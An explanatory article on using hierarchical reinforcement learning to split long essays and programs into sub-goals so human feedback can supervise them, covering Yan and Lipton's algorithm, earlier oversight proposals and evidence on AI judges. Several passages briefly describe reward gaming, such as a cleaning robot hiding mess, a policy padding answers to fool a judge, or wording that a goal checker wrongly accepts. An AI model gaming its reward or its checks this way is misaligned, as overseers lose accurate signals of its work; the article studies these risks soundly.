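# Splitting Long Essays and Programs into Sub-goals with Separate Policies, as a Way to Train AI on Human Feedback

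## What does it mean to split an essay or a program among several policies?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that grades what it did, and shifts towards behaviour that earns higher numbers. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the system has more than one level. One part picks intermediate goals, and other parts work out the steps that reach them. Researchers developed the method mostly on mazes and simulated robots. *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) applies it to training AI models on human judgement when the output is too long for a person to judge in one go. (Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on work that people cannot readily judge unaided.) In the paper's example, an argumentative essay, one policy chooses the arguments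 and other policies write them out.

### The essay as a chain of decisions

Suppose a language model has to write a 3,600-word essay in favour of closing a town centre to cars, made up of 12 arguments of 300 words each. Reinforcement learning treats the writing as a chain of decisions. At each step, the *state* is the essay so far, and the *action* is the next word the model writes. (Real models write in tokens, which are often pieces of words, but the difference doesn't matter here.) The action leads to a new state, the same essay one word longer. The *policy* is the rule for picking actions, a function $\pi(a \mid s)$ that gives the probability of each possible action $a$ in state $s$. The model's weights determine those probabilities, so training the policy means changing the weights.

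A *reward* is a number that arrives after a step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole essay:

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H$$

Here $H$ is the *horizon*, the number of steps the policy takes before its work is judged. Many treatments, including the survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but a plain sum is enough for an essay of fixed length. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return.

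Nobody has a formula for the reward of a good essay. Reinforcement learning from human feedback gets around this by learning the reward from people's choices, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing a person two outputs for the same prompt and asking which is better, and use these to train a *reward model*, which predicts how people would judge new outputs. Finally they train the policy to score well with the reward model. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

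$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The formula predicts that readers will split evenly between two essays with equal scores. If one essay scores a point higher, about 73% should prefer it, and if it scores two points higher, about 88% should. In the last step, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. The reward model only imitates human judgement, so without the penalty the policy may find text that scores well but reads badly.

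A *flat policy* is a single policy that writes the whole essay and learns from a judgement of the whole essay. It chooses 3,600 words, one at a time, before anyone judges the result. In standard practice, as Lambert describes it, the entire response counts as one action with one reward, so all 3,600 choices share that reward.

### Twelve choices and twelve short tasks

In the hierarchical version, a *high-level policy* reads the essay so far and chooses a *sub-goal*, such as "add an argument from the cost of road repairs". A *low-level policy* takes the sub-goal and writes up to 300 words that carry it out. Control then goes back to the high-level policy, which looks at the longer essay and chooses again. After 12 rounds the essay is complete. Writing $H_h$ for the high-level horizon and $H_l$ for the low-level one,

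$$H = H_h \times H_l = 12 \times 300 = 3{,}600$$

The split raises the number of decisions slightly, from 3,600 to 3,612, because the low-level policies still write every word and there are now 12 high-level choices as well. But no policy runs for more than 300 steps before somebody can look at its work, which is either a list of 12 arguments or a passage of 300 words. This attracts Yan and Lipton, who assume that people can give reliable feedback only on pieces of about that size.

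The *decomposition* is the particular way the task is divided, here into 12 arguments. A *goal function* connects the two levels. It takes the current state $s$ and a high-level action $a_h$ and returns the state $g(s, a_h)$ that counts as having achieved that action. In the essay, $s$ is the text so far, $a_h$ is "add an argument using X", and $g(s, a_h)$ is the text with that argument added. Although $g$ returns a single state, thousands of different passages would make the road-repair argument, so in practice a person or a model has to decide whether a given passage does.

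The high-level policy has its own sequential problem, because the arguments in a cogent essay build on one another. The right fifth argument depends on what the first four have established. A low-level policy can earn reward for clear structure and good diction as well as for making the argument it was given.

Programs can be split in much the same way. Take a program that reads a year of bank statements and prints what a household spent on food, rent and travel. Its main function calls four helper functions, which read the files, sort the payments into categories, add up each category and print the table. A high-level policy decides which helpers the program needs and what each takes in and returns, and low-level policies write the code inside them. The goal function maps "add a function that sorts payments" to the program with that function in place. The hierarchy of policies need not match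 the hierarchy of functions. The main function calls its helpers when the program runs, while the high-level policy hands out sub-goals when the program is being written, and it could ask for two helpers at once. Programs also have an advantage over essays, because a programmer can run a helper function alone to see whether it works.

### Feudal learning, options, MAXQ and goals

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) describes the oldest of the main forms, a system in which "managers" set tasks for "sub-managers", down to a bottom level that carries out the actions. Under its principle of reward hiding, a sub-manager earns reward for doing what its manager ordered, whether or not the order was wise. In the essay, the low-level policy would get full reward for a sound road-repair argument even if road repairs did not belong there. The lower levels can therefore become competent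 while the upper levels are still making poor choices. Under a second principle, information hiding, each level is not shown details that belong to another.

Dayan and Hinton tried this on a maze of 32 by 32 squares, with each manager's region divided into quarters. The feudal system was slower at first than an ordinary flat learner, because it wasted many moves on orders it could not carry out, but it later became much faster. They warned that they had hardly tuned either system. They also noted that every sub-manager has to learn every task its manager might set, including useless ones. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) later relaxed the strict rule by having the worker maximise a weighted sum, $R_t + \alpha R^I_t$, of the environment's own reward and a reward for following the manager's goal.

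Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, proposed *options*, each made up of a policy, a condition for stopping, and a set of states in which it may start. In their example of opening a door, the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. The option stops when the door is open, and it can start only where there is a door. An essay-writing option might be "give a worked example", which could start once the essay has made a general claim and would stop when the example is complete. The higher level chooses among options much as a flat policy chooses among single actions. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that options usually come as a finite list, whereas a feudal manager picks from a whole space of goals. Essays fit the options form a little awkwardly because the arguments one might put in them are closer to a space of goals than to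 a finite list.

In MAXQ, the programmer writes down the hierarchy in advance and the system learns how to carry out each part. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, illustrates it with a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. The whole task calls two subtasks, getting the passenger and delivering the passenger, and both of those call a third, driving to a given place, so the taxi has to learn to drive only once. The mathematical idea is to split the value of a choice in two:

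$$Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)$$

The value of calling subtask $a$ during task $i$ is the reward the subtask will earn, $V$, plus the reward the rest of the task will earn after the subtask ends, $C$. The taxi loses 1 point for each move and gains 20 for a delivery. If fetching the passenger takes five moves and delivering takes six, then without discounting $V$ is −5, $C$ is −6 + 20 = 14, and fetching the passenger has a value of 9. For the essay, $V$ is the value of the road-repair passage and $C$ is the value of everything that follows it. Dietterich warned that a system can learn the best policy for each subtask and still miss the best policy for the whole task.

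Yan and Lipton use the fourth form, *goal-conditioned* learning, in which the high-level policy sets a target state and the low-level policy tries to reach it. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied this to a simulated four-legged robot. At fixed intervals, the high-level policy set a target position for the robot's body and limbs, and the low-level policy earned more reward the closer the robot came to that target. Text has no measure of closeness to a goal as simple as physical distance.

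Their work also dealt with a problem in any system whose levels learn at the same time. Early in training, the lower policy may write a rambling passage for the sub-goal "argue from road repairs", so the records link that sub-goal to a poor result. Once the lower policy writes well, those records are out of date. Nachum and colleagues corrected old records by changing the goal in them. From ten candidates, they picked the goal that would make the *current* lower policy most likely to act as the old one had, and trained the higher policy on the amended record.

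### Exploration and credit assignment

People usually give two reasons for splitting the work among several policies. One is exploration, the search for behaviour worth learning from. A flat policy explores by varying words, which mostly gives the same essay in slightly worse prose, while a high-level policy explores by varying arguments, which gives a different essay. The other reason is *credit assignment*, working out which earlier decisions led to a result. If an essay scores badly, it is easier to find the weak argument among 12 than the word responsible among 3,600. Klissarov and colleagues list both reasons, along with the reuse of skills from one task to another.

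The evidence for both benefits is mixed. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) took four simulated robot tasks on which hierarchical systems did well and flat ones made almost no progress. They let a hierarchical system collect the experience and then trained a flat one on it. On three of the four tasks, the flat system did about as well, provided it learned from rewards added up over several steps. Most of the advantage had therefore come from exploration, and little from easier learning.

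Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, reach a different conclusion. They trained simulated robots on fixed recordings of up to a billion steps, so the learner did no exploring. None of four standard methods could solve all four of their tasks, and networks up to 35 times larger did not fix this. They argue that the long horizon was the cause, because these methods mostly estimate the value of each step from an estimate for the next, and the errors accumulate. Methods that shortened the horizon, some of them hierarchical, did much better. The two results are compatible if hierarchy helps with whichever problem most limits learning. In both papers, though, a learner without hierarchy got part of the same benefit by adding up rewards over several steps.

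Neither paper included experiments on text. A language model can already write fluent prose on most subjects before this training, whereas a robot starts with random movements, so exploration probably matters less for essays than it did for robots, and credit assignment matters more. Either way, splitting the essay restricts what can be written. A flat policy can in principle represent any way of writing the essay, but a decomposition into 12 separate arguments rules out an essay that develops one argument from beginning to end.

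### Splitting the writing and splitting the judging

Dividing the *production* of an output is easily confused with dividing its *evaluation*. Suppose a flat policy writes all 3,600 words of an essay, and a second model then summarises each argument or lists the flaws it can find, to help a human reader judge the essay faster. This divides the evaluation, but a single policy still does all the writing. Most proposals for scalable oversight divide evaluation in this way, including self-critique, summarisation and debate between models, which Yan and Lipton mention. To divide only the production, a high-level policy and its low-level policies could write the essay together, and a reader could then judge it from start to finish and give it one score.

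Yan and Lipton divide both along the same lines. The low-level policy wrote the road-repair passage to meet a sub-goal, so a reader can judge whether the passage meets it, and that judgment goes to the low-level policy. A critique of a flat policy's essay may find the same fault, but there is no separate policy to correct.

### Several policies or one model in several roles

Several policies can share one neural network. The formal theory defines a separate low-level policy for every pair of state and high-level action, which for an essay would mean a new policy for nearly every possible draft. A practical system would instead use one network that takes the sub-goal as part of its input. Klissarov and colleagues go further and argue that hierarchy is a property of the learning algorithm rather than the architecture, so a single network can serve at every level.

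Language models commonly use one policy for all roles. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) describes this as a predominant approach, and interest in separate policies for each role as more recent. In *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), the planner and the worker are the same model under different prompts. Some arrangements are in between. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), three roles share about 95% of the parameters and each has a small set of its own.

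Sharing weights between roles seems to help at first but hurt later. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compares shared weights with separate add-on weights for each role, using an eight-billion-parameter model that both searches and writes answers. The shared version was slightly ahead early in training, but the separate version overtook it and kept widening the gap. The paper's explanation is that the two roles push the same weights in different directions.

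Part of the disadvantage of sharing one model may come from how training weights its outputs. If every output gets equal weight regardless of length, a one-line choice of argument changes the model as much as the 300 words that carry it out. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) reports a test of this on a small model solving mathematics problems in several roles. When the roles with longer outputs were given more weight, the shared model reached 90% of the gain used for comparison at training step 136, instead of step 281.

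## Why might splitting the work make human feedback go further?

A person reading 240 words a minute needs 15 minutes for the 3,600-word essay about closing a town centre to cars. Each comparison used to train a reward model requires reading two essays of that length, so 10,000 comparisons would take 5,000 hours. The verdicts might also be unreliable, because by the eleventh argument the reader has half forgotten the second, and still has to weigh a strong opening against a muddled middle.

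Now suppose the reader compares two 300-word passages that both make the road-repair argument. This takes two and a half minutes, so half an hour gives 12 comparisons instead of one, each on a narrower question. Reading a list of the 12 arguments takes another minute or so. Someone who reads every passage of an essay still reads 3,600 words, but the same reading produces more judgements, each probably more reliable. Sampling may also save some reading, because if one network writes all the passages, feedback on some of them improves the others, and nobody has to read every passage of every essay.

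### The bounded-feedback assumption

Yan and Lipton turn the idea that people judge short outputs better than long ones into a strict limit. People can give reliable feedback on a sequence of steps $\tau$ only if

$$|\tau| \le \max(H_h, H_l)$$

that is, if the sequence is no longer than the larger of the high-level and low-level horizons. For the essay the limit is 300 steps, so the plan and the passages both qualify, while a flat policy gets no reliable feedback at all.

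If people can judge at most $L$ steps, a flat policy can write $L$ words under reliable supervision, and a two-level hierarchy can write up to $L^2$. With $L = 300$, the hierarchy can write up to 90,000 words, about the length of a novel.

The limit is on the number of steps a policy takes, though, which is a poor measure of a judge's effort. By that measure, a plan of 300 arguments is no harder to judge than 300 words, even though the judge has to imagine the passage each argument stands for. A reader who wants to judge the ninth passage in context also has to read the 2,400 words before it.

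In their theoretical paper, Yan and Lipton assume the limit without measuring it. They support the claim that long outputs are slow to judge even with AI help by citing earlier work, including a project on summarising books that measured labelling costs. A sharp cut-off makes the mathematics tractable, but real readers' judgement presumably gets worse gradually as outputs get longer.

### Earlier ways to stretch human judgement

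The proposal to use hierarchical reinforcement learning to make human feedback go further dates back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot's reward would reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. Training has to rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can satisfy those by hiding the mess.

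One remedy Amodei and colleagues suggested is a chain of command much like Dayan and Hinton's managers and sub-managers. The top-level agent rarely receives reward, but it gives its sub-agents "synthetic" reward for completing the actions it delegates. Every level is trained, but only the top one needs the scarce, careful judgements, because each agent judges the ones below it. Amodei and colleagues did not test this, and they noted in a footnote that sub-agents might not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as that agent might not serve the human's. In the essay, a low-level policy could learn to write passages that earn reward from the high-level policy but satisfy no reader. Yan and Lipton reduce this risk by having people judge the low-level work.

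*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification*. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. This makes the copies slightly better, so the person can use them on slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The person guides the training through how they divide the question and combine the results, without anyone grading the answers. A second model learns to imitate those decisions to save the person's time.

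They tried it on five artificial problems:

- following a reshuffling of 64 items through many repetitions
- working out a variable from a chain of assignments
- adding up a function over all inputs that match a pattern
- finding the shortest path through a network
- finding which tree in a forest contains a given point

To find where an item lands after 32 reshuffles, for example, the system works out where it lands after 16, and then where the item in that position lands after another 16. A hand-written algorithm stood in for the person. The system consulted it 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the problem, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification still trained the model on a great many questions and used about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training, but the system generated those answers itself.

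This is good evidence that a little guidance on how to divide a problem can replace a lot of guidance on the answers, at least when the right division is already known. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments do not show whether people can divide messy real tasks. Their method also discards the hierarchy when training ends, leaving a flat policy that may solve the problem in a quite different way.

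*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes splitting up the work of evaluation while keeping a person as the judge. In its example, one agent writes an entire fantasy novel. Other agents help the person evaluate it by summarising the plot, checking the spelling, tracing how the characters develop and assessing the flow of the prose. The person's evaluations train a reward model, which trains the writer. The method is called *recursive reward modelling* because the helpers have already been trained in the same way on their easier tasks.

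The scheme depends on work being easier to evaluate than to produce, which Leike and colleagues assume. They also point out that the helpers have to cover everything that matters, because the writer may make any aspect they neglect worse. They did not determine whether mistakes would grow from one generation of helpers to the next.

A short passage in the same paper is closer to what Yan and Lipton later formalised. It suggests giving low-level feedback on spelling, fluency and tone, and high-level feedback on plot and character, which a reader can't judge from a single paragraph. If the policy has matching levels, each kind of feedback can train the level it applies to.

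### How developers judge long outputs now

Comparisons by human experts are still the usual standard for checking other methods, but they are slow and expensive. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests AI models on professional work, comparisons took more than an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that an oncologist's labels can cost up to $500 an hour.

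Much current training avoids this expense. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer or run tests on the code. For open-ended writing, developers increasingly use *rubrics*, lists of criteria that an AI judge applies to each output. In the version that *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes, the judge decides separately whether the output meets each of $K$ criteria, and the score is

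$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k m_k$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if the output meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. A rubric for the essay might give 5 points for estimating the cost of road repairs and 3 for answering shopkeepers' objections, and deduct 2 for repeating an argument. An essay that does all three scores 6. After rescaling, the score serves as the reward.

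People don't have to write the rubric either. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes it from a reference answer and labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a common pitfall. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), two models draft rubrics for long factual answers and a third merges them. An answer can then be rewarded without a person reading it.

A rubric divides the judgement into criteria rather than passages, so the judge may still need to read the whole essay to decide on one criterion. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) that longer rubrics also need more requests to the judge. *TRCA* (2026) divides the judgement into parts as well, using an AI judge to apply rubrics to each step of a long task.

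The reliability of these judges depends heavily on what they have to decide. *MKA* (2026) used an AI judge to mark professional work against objective criteria, such as computed values and required fields. The judge agreed with human experts 96.2% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results on research reports, surveys, creative writing and other long outputs, with an average length of about 9,250 tokens. Across 32 combinations of model and judging method, mean accuracy was 0.56, compared with 0.5 for choosing between two outputs at random. The best combination reached 0.67. One judge gave 9.26 to a 12,000-token answer that spent only a few sentences on the user's question, while the human score was 5.87.

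Chen and colleagues found that AI judges' accuracy generally fell as outputs got longer in three of their six datasets, but some judges did better on longer creative writing. This result does not directly test the bounded-feedback assumption about people, but it suggests that length is only part of the problem and that a single length limit is too simple.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 marked 56 student projects an average of 41 points out of 100 below the teaching assistants, and GPT-6 Sol marked them 48 points below. Training depends mainly on differences between scores, so uniform harshness would do little damage. The correlations with the assistants' marks, 0.74 and 0.61, matter more, and they still allow much disagreement about which project is better. Some of that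 disagreement may be unavoidable. For business case studies, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.54 between AI and human scores, which was close to the agreement among the human graders.

Human reading time therefore no longer limits how many rewards a developer can produce, but it still limits how many of them people can check and how much expert judgement is available to correct the judges. AI help reduces the reading but doesn't eliminate it. *PlaylistEval* (2026) used a model to pick out the relevant moments in long videos and still needed 87 hours of human annotation.

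### Whole documents and separate criteria

The best recent evidence against dividing up the judging comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of legal writing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers either scored documents against an expert rubric or chose the better of two whole documents. The direct comparisons favoured the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for the rubric scores. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for rubric scoring. On about three-quarters of the rubric's criteria, documents of different quality received the same score, so the rubric left out much of what distinguished them.

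However, the better documents were usually longer. After a follow-up in which the worse document was longer, Yang and colleagues estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Less than two minutes is a short time to compare two legal documents, so some lawyers may have used length as a shortcut. A rubric criterion is also different from a passage of text. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that smaller questions always get better answers.

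### Could AI critics make splitting unnecessary?

If an AI critic can read the whole essay and either score it or show a person where it goes wrong, there seems little reason to constrain how the essay is written. Some evidence supports this. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on difficult tasks than the model alone or people without it. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), AI judges with fact-checking tools matched the correct verdicts on long factual answers more often than human annotators did.

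But better criticism does not necessarily make people better judges. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described critic models at OpenAI that missed fewer bugs in code than ordinary ChatGPT. People who used the critics were somewhat more accurate on average, but the difference could have been noise. Leike expected that stronger models might show a clearer effect.

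The main reply to the objection is that the policy also learns from the critic's errors. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model with five different AI judges and got substantially different results. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, which is reassuring if the errors are scattered. A judge that consistently mistakes broad coverage for a real answer is more worrying, because the policy can learn to give broad coverage instead of answering.

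Someone also has to supervise the critic. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a contest in which the overseer's chance of success depends on its own capabilities and those of the system it oversees. A critic much weaker than the writer may miss a flaw that runs through a 3,600-word essay. Giving it one passage at a time could help, and a person checking its verdict would have less to read.

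Splitting and AI criticism can therefore work together, but the case for splitting looks weak where a critic can check facts and figures across the whole output, as in *MKA*. It looks stronger for open-ended writing, where critics are less reliable, although the lawyers' results suggest that judging the pieces separately may also lose the most there.

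## How is each part rewarded so that the parts fit together?

If readers scored each passage only on how well it read, training would push the low-level policies towards impressive passages that might not fit together. Suppose the second argument in the essay on closing a town centre to cars is meant to cover road repairs, and the third is meant to use the repair costs to argue for better buses. If the low-level policy writes a lively second passage about air pollution instead, the third argument will lack the repair costs it depends on.

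A low-level policy must therefore write a good passage and leave the essay in a state where the next part can begin. Ideally, its reward would include the value of everything that could still follow. Nobody knows that value during training, because it depends on policies that are still learning. Yan and Lipton use the goal state as a substitute. If the high-level policy asked for the road-repair argument, a draft that contains that argument counts as a good place to stop.

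### A bonus for reaching the goal

Yan and Lipton first assume that people give numerical scores. Each word earns an ordinary reward $r$ between 0 and 1, and the low-level policy earns a bonus $\kappa$ if it finishes in the goal state:

$$r_l(s', a') = r(s', a') + \kappa \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{last step and } s' = g(s, a_h)]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the policy is on its last step and has reached the goal, and 0 otherwise. The size of the bonus is

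$$\kappa = \max(C,\ 2H_hH_l)$$

In a short version of the essay, with four arguments of 100 words each, $H_h = 4$ and $H_l = 100$. A passage can earn at most 100 points of ordinary reward and the whole essay at most 400, and the bonus for reaching a goal, $\kappa$, is at least 800. If $\kappa$ is 800, a passage that scores 90 but misses its goal gets 90 points, while one that scores 60 and reaches its goal gets 860. Every passage that reaches the goal gets the same bonus, so the ordinary score determines which of them earns the most.

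$C$ is a constant large enough that the best-scoring policy always reaches the goal. This matters when actions have uncertain results, because a policy might otherwise risk missing the goal to collect more of the ordinary reward. The result of adding a word to a draft is certain, so any $C$ above 100 is enough here, and $2H_hH_l$ sets the bonus.

The factor of 2 comes from the proof, which counts two effects of missing a goal. First, it can reduce what the rest of the essay could earn by up to 400 points. Second, the algorithm plans with an optimistic estimate of what the rest of the essay will earn, and that estimate may be more inflated for the draft it planned to have than for the draft it got. This difference can be as much as another 400 points.

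If the bonus for reaching the goal is small, the parts could fit together badly. Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, give the example of a sub-task with two possible end states, worth 1 and 0.99. A low-level policy that always ends in the second state scores within 1% of the best policy but never finishes where the best policy would, so the high-level policy always makes its next choice from the wrong place. With a bonus of 800, a low-level policy that misses the goal loses at least 700 points, however good the prose is. A low-level policy whose average score is within 7 points of the best can therefore miss the goal in at most 1% of attempts.

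In *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, Murphy (2026) considers two actions that complete a goal with the same immediate reward. One leaves the system close to many valuable future goals, and the other leaves it stuck. If the calculation stops when the goal is reached, both actions get the same value, so Murphy adds the value of the next high-level decision. Yan and Lipton don't need this addition because their goal is a single state, and the future is the same whichever route reaches it.

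Goals in writing are much looser than that. Two passages may both make the road-repair argument, but one may also use up the material on buses that the next passage needed. A more detailed goal could rule this out, but it would be harder to reach and check. Adding the value of what follows, as Murphy does, requires the estimate that Yan and Lipton wanted to avoid.

### Why the high-level problem keeps shifting

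The high-level policy's records go out of date as the low-level policies improve, as with the simulated robot of Nachum and colleagues. Early in training, the sub-goal "add the road-repair argument" might produce the intended draft in 30% of attempts and earn 30 points, but later it might succeed 95% of the time and earn 75.

Yan and Lipton's algorithm plans as if the low-level policies will reach every sub-goal, rather than estimating the results of high-level actions from past attempts. For example, the planned result of choosing the argument about road repairs is always the draft with that argument added. This assumption is wrong at first, but it becomes more accurate as the bonus trains the low-level policies, and it is exactly right for the policies the algorithm is trying to find.

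*Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal, 2023) uses a simpler method. The high-level policy learns only from attempts in which the low-level policy reached its sub-goal. This makes the results of each high-level choice more stable, but the rewards still change as the low-level policy gets better at reaching the same sub-goals.

### How the algorithm works

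Yan and Lipton call their algorithm Hier-UCB-VI, after a standard flat algorithm, UCB-VI. "UCB" stands for upper confidence bound, the highest value an option could plausibly have given the evidence so far. The algorithm chooses the option with the highest bound. If that option turns out to be worse than its bound suggested, the new evidence lowers the bound and the algorithm switches to another.

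For each new essay, the algorithm goes through four steps:

1. For every sub-task it has tried, meaning a particular draft and the argument to add to it, it takes the average ordinary score and adds an allowance for uncertainty.
2. It works backwards from the last argument to estimate the value of each possible choice.
3. The high-level policy takes the choice with the highest estimate, the low-level policy writes the passage, and a person scores it. This repeats until the essay is complete.
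4. The scores train the low-level policies, and the total for each passage becomes the high-level policy's reward for choosing it.

The calculation in step 2 is

$$Q_i(s, a_h) = \min\big(H_hH_l,\ U(s, a_h) + V_{i+1}(g(s, a_h))\big)$$

where $U$ is the optimistic estimate from step 1 and $V_{i+1}$ is the estimated value of the best way to continue from the goal state. No estimate can exceed 400, the most the whole essay can earn. A choice the algorithm has never tried starts at 400, which encourages it to try that choice.

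Suppose the last argument could be about road repairs or air quality. Road-repair passages have averaged 70 over many attempts, with an allowance of 5, while air-quality passages have averaged 62 over a few attempts, with an allowance of 25. Nothing follows the last argument, so each estimate is just the average plus the allowance. That gives 75 for road repairs and 87 for air quality, so the algorithm picks air quality. If new air-quality passages also average 62, their estimate falls as the allowance shrinks. Once the allowance is below 13, the algorithm goes back to road repairs.

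After $n$ attempts at a sub-task, the allowance is

$$b(n) = \frac{\overline{R}_n + \beta\sqrt{n}}{n} - \frac{\kappa m_n}{n}$$

Here $\overline{R}_n$ is a guaranteed limit on the *regret* in that sub-task, which is the reward lost during learning compared with always using the best policy. The $\beta\sqrt{n}$ term accounts for luck, and $m_n$ is the number of attempts that missed the goal. Misses reduce the allowance because the regret includes 800 points for each miss as well as the points lost to weaker writing. If the limit is 5,000 and the policy has missed four times, the misses account for 3,200, which leaves roughly 1,800 for weaker writing. This lowers the limit on how much better the best policy could write than the average so far.

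People only have to score the passages, not the plan. This works because numerical scores put passages on different arguments on the same scale, unlike comparisons between two versions of the same argument.

### Adding losses and multiplying them

The main theorem limits the total regret over $K$ essays:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^* - V^{\pi_k}\right) \le \tilde{O}\left(\sum_{c}\left[\overline{R}_{N_c} + H_hH_l\sqrt{N_c}\right]\right)$$

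The left side is the total regret, which adds up the points each essay loses compared with the best hierarchical policy. On the right, $c$ runs over the distinct sub-tasks, $N_c$ is the number of times the algorithm has attempted each one, and $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. Training the whole hierarchy therefore reduces to learning the separate sub-tasks, and any learner with a suitable guarantee will work. With UCB-VI, the bound on total regret grows with $\sqrt{K}$, so with a hundred times as many essays, the bound is about ten times as large in total and about a tenth as large per essay.

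Yan and Lipton relate this to whether mistakes grow from one generation of AI helpers to the next, a question Leike and colleagues left open. The theorem does not answer that question, because its low-level policies write parts of the same essay and people score them directly.

Suppose a piece of work has ten parts, each of which succeeds 95% of the time. If the whole succeeds only when every part does, and failures are independent, it succeeds $0.95^{10}$ of the time, or about 60%. If each part instead contributes a tenth of the value regardless of the others, the whole achieves 95% of the maximum value on average.

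A sum can limit the losses in the first case as well as the second, so the theorem doesn't show that essays belong to the second. If ten parts each have a 5% chance of ruining the whole, the sum gives a limit of 50%, and the actual chance of failure is 40%. If each part is 99.5% reliable, the sum is 5% and the chain fails 4.9% of the time. Yan and Lipton's sum similarly counts each missed goal as the most damage it could do to the rest of the essay. Their result means that small losses in the parts can't cause a disproportionate loss in the whole, but one bad part can still do great damage.

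*Efficient Exploitation of Hierarchical Structure in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Drappo, Robert and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar limit for a case much closer to the chain. The system earns a reward of 1 if it finishes in the final goal state and 0 otherwise. Each sub-task is rewarded the same way, so the value of a low-level policy is its probability of reaching the sub-goal. The planner uses an optimistic estimate of that probability instead of assuming success.

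Their limit is also a sum over sub-tasks, but it includes an extra term for sub-goals that even the best low-level policy sometimes misses. If that policy misses 5% of the time, the term grows in proportion to the number of attempts, so the limit doesn't guarantee that the average loss falls to zero. The term arises partly because the algorithm abandons an episode as soon as the low-level policy misses a sub-goal.

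### Goals that are hard to reach or recognise

Yan and Lipton avoid this extra term by assuming that, in every sub-task, some policy reaches the goal with certainty. For the short essay, this means some policy can take any argument the high-level policy chooses and make it in 100 words, whatever the draft already contains. They defend the assumption by pointing out that people already know how to set good goals, for instance by outlining an essay before expanding each point.

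This defence is fair when a person has supplied sensible goals, but a high-level policy that is still learning may choose poor ones. It could set the road-repair argument as a goal after the draft has dismissed road repairs as unimportant, and 100 words may not be enough to resolve the contradiction.

Jonsson and colleagues show why failures matter even when they are unavoidable. If the best policy reaches a goal only some of the time, another policy could succeed almost as often but end up somewhere quite different when it fails, for example by no longer heading for the goal. Their guarantee requires less than a goal that is always reachable. Roughly, a policy that scores nearly as well as the best one in a sub-task must also end in nearly the same states and collect nearly the same ordinary reward. However, in every example they know of that meets these conditions, the best policy ends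 in a single state with certainty. They leave open whether hierarchy saves samples only when sub-tasks have goals of this kind.

Someone also has to decide whether a passage has reached its goal. Murphy deals with uncertain cases by estimating the probability $\sigma$ that the goal is complete. When the low-level policy declares that it has finished, its reward is

$$\bar{r} = \sigma r + (1 - \sigma)r_{\min}$$

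where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest possible reward. A policy that declares success too early therefore tends to lose points. Murphy notes that the model estimating $\sigma$ needs independent evidence, because it would learn nothing from using its own estimates as the correct answers. For essays, this evidence could be people's judgements of whether passages make the arguments they were supposed to make.

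These judgements would have to be accurate because the bonus is so large. If a low-level policy found a kind of wording that the model wrongly accepted as reaching the goal, the policy would gain 800 points, eight times the most it could earn for good writing.

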